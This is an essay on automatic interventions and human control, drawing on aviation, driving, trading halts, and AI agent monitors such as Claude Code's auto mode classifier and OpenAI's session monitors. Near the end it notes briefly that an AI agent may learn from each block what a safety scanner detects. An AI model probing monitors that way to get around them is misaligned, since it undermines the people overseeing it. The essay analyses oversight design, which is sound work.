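People can lose five things when a system monitors them and intervenes automatically. The system can *block an action*, such as a trade or a lane change, and people may be unable to *override* the intervention. Monitoring can reduce their *privacy*, and relying on a machine for months can weaken their *attention and skill*. They also lose their *say in the rule* when somebody else writes it without consulting them.

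| | Blocked action | Override | Privacy | Attention and skill | Say in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | A few seconds of flying | Kept | Hardly affected | Some pilots expected to fly differently | Test pilots helped set the trigger |
| US trading halt at 7% | 15 minutes of trading | None | Hardly affected | Hardly affected | Public comment |
| EU distraction warning | Nothing | Off until the next start | A camera follows the driver's gaze | Unknown | Only through governments |
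| Claude Code's auto mode | Some of the agent's commands | Kept for most blocks | A classifier reads the user's messages | Less practice in reviewing commands | Users can add rules |
| OpenAI's reports to the police | Nothing | None | Staff read conversations and report the user | Hardly affected | None |

People can lose one kind of control without losing another. A trading halt stops everyone from trading but needs no personal information. When a system reports someone to the police, it exposes what they wrote in confidence, though they can keep typing. Restoring one kind of control can also reduce another. Developers who have to approve every command gain a veto, but the approvals use up their attention.

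### The ten levels of automation

Engineers often describe control with a single scale, which Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) uses a simplified version with ten levels, and *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) includes an extra level between 6 and 7.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
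| 1 | Nothing | Flying by hand |
| 2–4 | Offers every option, a few, or only one | A chatbot's suggestion to take a break (level 4) |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Claude Code with manual approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | Auto-GCAS |
| 6.5 | Announces what it is about to do, then does it | A car that sounds an alert as it starts emergency braking |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A trading halt |
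| 8–9 | Acts, then informs the person only on request, or only if it is programmed to | A spam filter that moves messages without notice (level 8) |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | A car's fuel injection |

People have final authority up to level 5, so automatic interventions start at level 6. Level 6.5 is for emergencies that leave no time for a veto but where acting without notice could startle the person. Inagaki puts Auto-GCAS at level 6 because a pilot who responds to its warning keeps control. The other examples fit the levels only roughly.

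In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by applying it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The collision warning system on airliners, TCAS, does the first two almost entirely by itself, but it only advises the pilots to climb or descend, which is level 4. In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany. One crew descended as TCAS advised, but the other crew also descended, although TCAS had advised them to climb.

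A higher level of automation doesn't always demand more from the person. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Expected completion time was shortest at level 6, where operators have a few seconds to veto an action. Level 7, where they hear about the action afterwards, put the least mental load on them, and one likely reason is that they don't have to examine the action before it happens.

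The scale also combines two questions, whether the person can stop the machine and whether they know what it is doing. This makes MCAS hard to place. It gave pilots no message when it acted, which suggests a level near the top, but they could cut its power with two switches. Manheim and Homewood add that such scales concentrate on deciding and acting and neglect how people make sense of a situation, where many of the failures begin. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scale is still convenient for describing who acts first, but it is a poor measure of how much control a person has lost.

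### Why a machine should sometimes act unasked

Human-centred automation is a common engineering principle that people must always have final authority over a machine. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses probabilities to argue that giving people final authority is sometimes unsafe.

In their main example, the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. A computer monitors both the traffic and the driver. Let $s$ be the probability that it recognises the danger, $b$ the probability that it notices the driver isn't braking, and $r$ the probability that a warned driver brakes in time. The chances of preventing a crash are then

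$$P_{\text{warning}} = s\,b\,r, \qquad P_{\text{automatic braking}} = s\,b.$$

Automatic braking can't do worse than a warning, because $r$ is never more than 1. If $s$ is 95%, $b$ is 99% and $r$ is 80%, automatic braking prevents 94% of these crashes and a warning prevents 75%.

Both designs produce the same number of false alarms, but a needless warning is annoying, whereas needless braking may cause the car behind to crash into this one. Suppose that out of a million moments when the driver isn't braking, 100 are dangerous, and the computer mistakes 0.1% of the safe ones for dangerous. Automatic braking prevents about 19 more crashes than a warning would, and either design intervenes needlessly about 990 times. Automatic braking is therefore better if a crash is more than about 53 times as bad as the extra harm from braking needlessly instead of warning needlessly. This condition seems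 likely to hold at low speed on an empty street, but much less likely to hold on a crowded motorway.

Inagaki and Sheridan also analyse a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can sound a warning, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a moment (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most crashes because it works even if the driver keeps trying to change lanes. But if the computer is wrong about the other lane, a driver with soft protection can still change lanes by steering harder, while one with hard protection loses the chance.

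In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which blocks a driver's action, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people welcome a machine that does what they failed to do but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. If so, people object to being blocked for reasons that accident figures don't measure.

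### The assumptions behind the argument

The formulas assume that the computer carries out its action reliably and that its errors in judging the traffic and the driver are independent. Independence strongly affects the rate of false alarms. When a driver is staying in lane beside an empty one, a lane-change warning goes off only if the computer wrongly concludes both that the driver is about to move over and that the other lane is unsafe. If it makes each mistake 1% of the time, both happen together once in 10,000 cases when the mistakes are independent, but once in 100 when the same fault causes both.

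The comparison also assumes that the warning and the braking start at the same moment. A computer that waits longer can collect more evidence and raise fewer false alarms, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. This delay strengthens the case for automatic action. The designers of Auto-GCAS found that pilots would accept a takeover only at a point too late for a warning to help.

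Perhaps the weakest assumption is that people behave the same way after they get used to the machine. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently. For three trials, they judged for themselves when to brake harder. For the next seven, they received an alert whenever the car ahead braked too hard for the system. In the eleventh trial, the car ahead braked hard but no alert came, and the students responded significantly late. The value of $r$ measured in early trials would therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a trusted system fails.

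### An engine failure during take-off

In Inagaki's best-known example, an engine seems to fail as the aircraft accelerates along the runway. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which the crew calculates for each take-off. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to slow down. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft covers 140 metres of runway in two seconds.

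Inagaki published a probability model of this decision in 2000. It allows for false alerts from the sensor and for a pilot who misreads the situation or can't decide whether the alert is real. A simplified version shows how the answer depends on speed. Suppose that 20% of alerts are false, and that a computer would stop the aircraft after every alert below V1. A pilot hesitates in 10% of cases and otherwise decides correctly. If $R$ is the cost of a needless stop and $H$ the cost of hesitating, the computer should decide when

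$$0.1\,H > 0.2\,R, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad H > 2R.$$

The pilot should decide when the plane is far below V1, because plenty of runway is left and a one-second hesitation does little harm. Just below V1, that delay can turn a safe stop into an overrun, and $H$ may be hundreds of times $R$.

Inagaki's full model leads to a similar conclusion, that the decision should be neither fully automatic nor always the pilot's. The pilot should have authority at low speeds, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the situation.

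One alternative is to keep the pilot in charge and improve the display. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. A display could show "go" or "abort" instead. Inagaki proved that a pilot with permanent authority would need such a display. But in experiments, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than letting authority pass to the computer.

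The argument fails if the machine is often wrong when it matters, or if a mistaken intervention is as dangerous as the accident it is meant to prevent. Both were true of MCAS. The argument is also weak when a person has time to check, as with most payments, or when nobody can say what the right action is, as with an ambiguous message to a chatbot.

A machine with authority to act can also work against the person using it. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally put the autopilot into a mode for abandoning the landing, then tried to land without properly cancelling it. The autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and opposed it with greater force, and the aircraft crashed. Knowing how likely the person or the machine is to be right doesn't help much if neither can detect that they are working against each other.

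### The ironies of automation

The students who braked late illustrate a problem that *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They automate the parts they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must notice when the automation fails and then take over. This is harder than the original job, and the operator gets less practice at it.

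Manual skill fades first in its finer points, such as timing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct, sometimes repeatedly. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner when taking over during a fault, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

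Operators also need to know what has been happening in the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who responds to a sudden alarm has no time for this. We also can't expect them to have followed everything from the start, since even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

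Good automation can make this worse by hiding faults. If a valve slowly clogs, the controller may compensate by opening it further, and the readings will look normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Her final irony is that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene. The FAA likewise says that pilots' proficiency depends on how often they perform a task, and that automation can increase their workload when something goes wrong.

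How much this matters depends on the situation when a person takes over. Auto-GCAS returns control with the aircraft upright and climbing, so the pilot needs no special skill to continue. Auto mode in Claude Code is closer to the industrial plants Bainbridge described, because it prompts the developer for help after repeated blocks, when the case is likely to be unusual and the developer may not have reviewed a command for hours.

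In Anthropic's recent experiment with AI agents, testers rejected fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on, which shows how quickly attention can fade. They had not necessarily lost any skill, since a rest might have restored their performance. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test how well developers review commands unaided before and after several months of using auto mode, and compare them with developers who kept approving commands by hand. The experiment also weakens the argument that manual approval preserves skill, because people who approve prompts without reading them aren't practising much either.

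Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should include general strategies as well as fixed responses. Bainbridge agrees with Inagaki and Sheridan that the response has to be automatic when a failure develops within seconds. But she adds that if this response can't be made reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas don't include this condition.

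### Does oversight require the power to intervene?

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) take nearly the opposite position to Inagaki and Sheridan. They would let AI decide low-risk matters alone, have people supervise it on medium-risk ones, and let it only advise on high-risk ones. They argue that people must be able to reject or change the AI's proposals in decisions about life and safety, and that a design that blocks their decisions undermines human control.

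This works well for a medical diagnosis, where a doctor has time to disagree, but badly for a fighter jet about to hit the ground, where the risk is at its highest and the pilot may be unconscious. Sorting decisions by risk alone ignores how much time is available and whether anyone can decide. However, Liu and Xu also say responsibility can stay with people who are not operating a system from moment to moment. On that reading, Auto-GCAS could count as under human control because its designers and test pilots decided in advance when it should act.

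In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that reviewing a system and being able to intervene in it are inseparable. Someone who sees a mistake must be able to do something about it. Herrmann doesn't want people to watch constantly, and regards frequent interventions as a sign that someone should change the system.

Herrmann treats an intervention as a temporary change, after which the automation resumes. Some truck drivers switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances, because it brakes needlessly when cars merge close in front, and they sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and signals when it is active again. Drivers could also change a threshold for one journey or take over completely for a few minutes. These options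 come from analysis, not experiments with users, so it is not yet known which of them people could manage under pressure.

The same distinction helps explain why some overrides are better than others. The EU's distraction warning comes back on when the car is restarted, so a driver can't turn it off once and leave it off. The switches that stopped MCAS were more like an emergency stop, since they also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed.

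Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, while Herrmann combines them. *Control* prevents failures before or while a system runs. *Oversight* consists of governance and of reviews that detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent the next one. OpenAI's original monitor provided oversight because it reviewed sessions after they had ended. The company gained control as well when it added a monitor that could pause a session.

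The difference matters because organisations can describe either arrangement as "human oversight". Oversight may be enough for a bank that reviews fraudulent payments the next morning, since it may still be able to reverse them, but not when the money has gone or someone has died. Manheim and Homewood say oversight can prevent a failure only if somebody can also use a control in time.

Review can be useful even without the power to intervene, so Herrmann's claim is too strong if it means otherwise. An accident report can lead other companies to fix the same fault, even though it can't help the victims. Herrmann's principle matters most for the individual whom a rule affects, because better performance next year doesn't help someone whose car won't start tonight.

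### Rules people accept in advance

A person can't always intervene at the moment of danger, but may have decided earlier what should happen. A pilot who checks before take-off that Auto-GCAS is on chooses to let it take over if they black out. Someone who gives a payment agent a spending limit makes a similar choice. The automatic intervention may express the person's choice better than what they would do in the moment. Herrmann's list of interventions also includes rules that a user sets for a later period.

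This argument holds only if the person knew about the rule, could have refused it without unreasonable hardship, and can change it later. Airline pilots could not have accepted MCAS in this sense, because Boeing hadn't told them about it.

It is harder to decide how much control users should keep when they change their minds. Suppose a chatbot user names a friend whom the company may contact in a crisis, then has a crisis and asks the company not to call. Always obeying such requests would make the earlier choice pointless, but never obeying them would put a past decision above a present one, even though the friendship may have ended. One solution is to let users decide in advance how hard it should be to cancel, for instance by setting a one-day delay before any change takes effect.

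Keeping a default setting is weaker evidence of what users want, because a developer who starts in auto mode and never opens the settings may like it, may not care, or may not know there is an alternative. Anthropic could find out more by starting some new users in auto mode and others with manual approval. If 90% of the first group stayed and 80% of the second switched to auto mode, the default would match what most people want. If 90% of both groups stayed where they started, that would be almost no evidence of what they want. Anthropic could still defend the default on the grounds that it blocks more dangerous commands, but that would require evidence about safety and wouldn't show that users agreed to it.

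Consent is even less useful for rules that protect other people, such as one that stops drunk drivers. A trading halt also has to apply to everyone, since a trader who could opt out would sell while the others waited.

A say in making the rule can replace individual consent here, both for the people the rule protects and for those it may wrongly stop. Sober drivers, for example, would suffer every false alarm from an alcohol detector without having done anything to justify it, so they have a strong claim to a low error rate and a quick way to clear themselves.

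### Six tests for an intervention

These arguments lead to six practical questions about any automatic intervention. A "no" is sometimes acceptable, but the rule's designer should be able to explain why.

| Question | What a "no" can cost | When a "no" may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Is it reversible? | A mistake becomes permanent | Waiting would probably cause worse permanent harm |
| Is it brief? | A small restriction grows into a large one | The danger lasts just as long |
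| Is it announced? | People are startled or work against the machine | A warning would help someone evade the rule |
| Is it explained? | People can't correct the cause | There is no time, and an explanation follows |
| Can the person override it? | A false alarm traps them | It protects others, or the person is unable to judge |
| Can the person appeal? | A mistaken judgement stays on record | The intervention has no lasting effect |

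The need for an appeal depends on how long the system keeps control and whether the person can override it. Auto-GCAS hardly needs one, because it returns control within seconds and the pilot can override it. A car that locks out a driver it judges to be drunk can't offer an ordinary override, since drunk drivers would use it. It therefore needs a fast appeal, such as a breath test on the spot, because a sober driver who is locked out may have to get to work.

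Even a fast appeal can't undo an irreversible intervention, such as a report to the police, so someone other than the person who proposed it should review the case beforehand if time allows. The explanation for an intervention may also have to be less detailed when it could help someone get around the rule. For example, an AI agent may learn from each block what a scanner detects. The agent's user can still receive the full reason.

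A system can pass all six tests and still invade people's privacy or weaken their skills. For example, a distraction warning can be brief, clear and easy to switch off while its camera records far more than the warning needs. Designers have to ask separately what data the monitor keeps, how long it keeps them and who can use them.

Skill should be tested separately, because an override is of little use to someone who no longer knows when to use it. An organisation could do this by giving its staff occasional exercises with known answers. Bainbridge warns against making the real system fail more often to give operators practice, since they would stop trusting it. The exercises should therefore use a simulator or old cases, where a wrong answer harms nobody.
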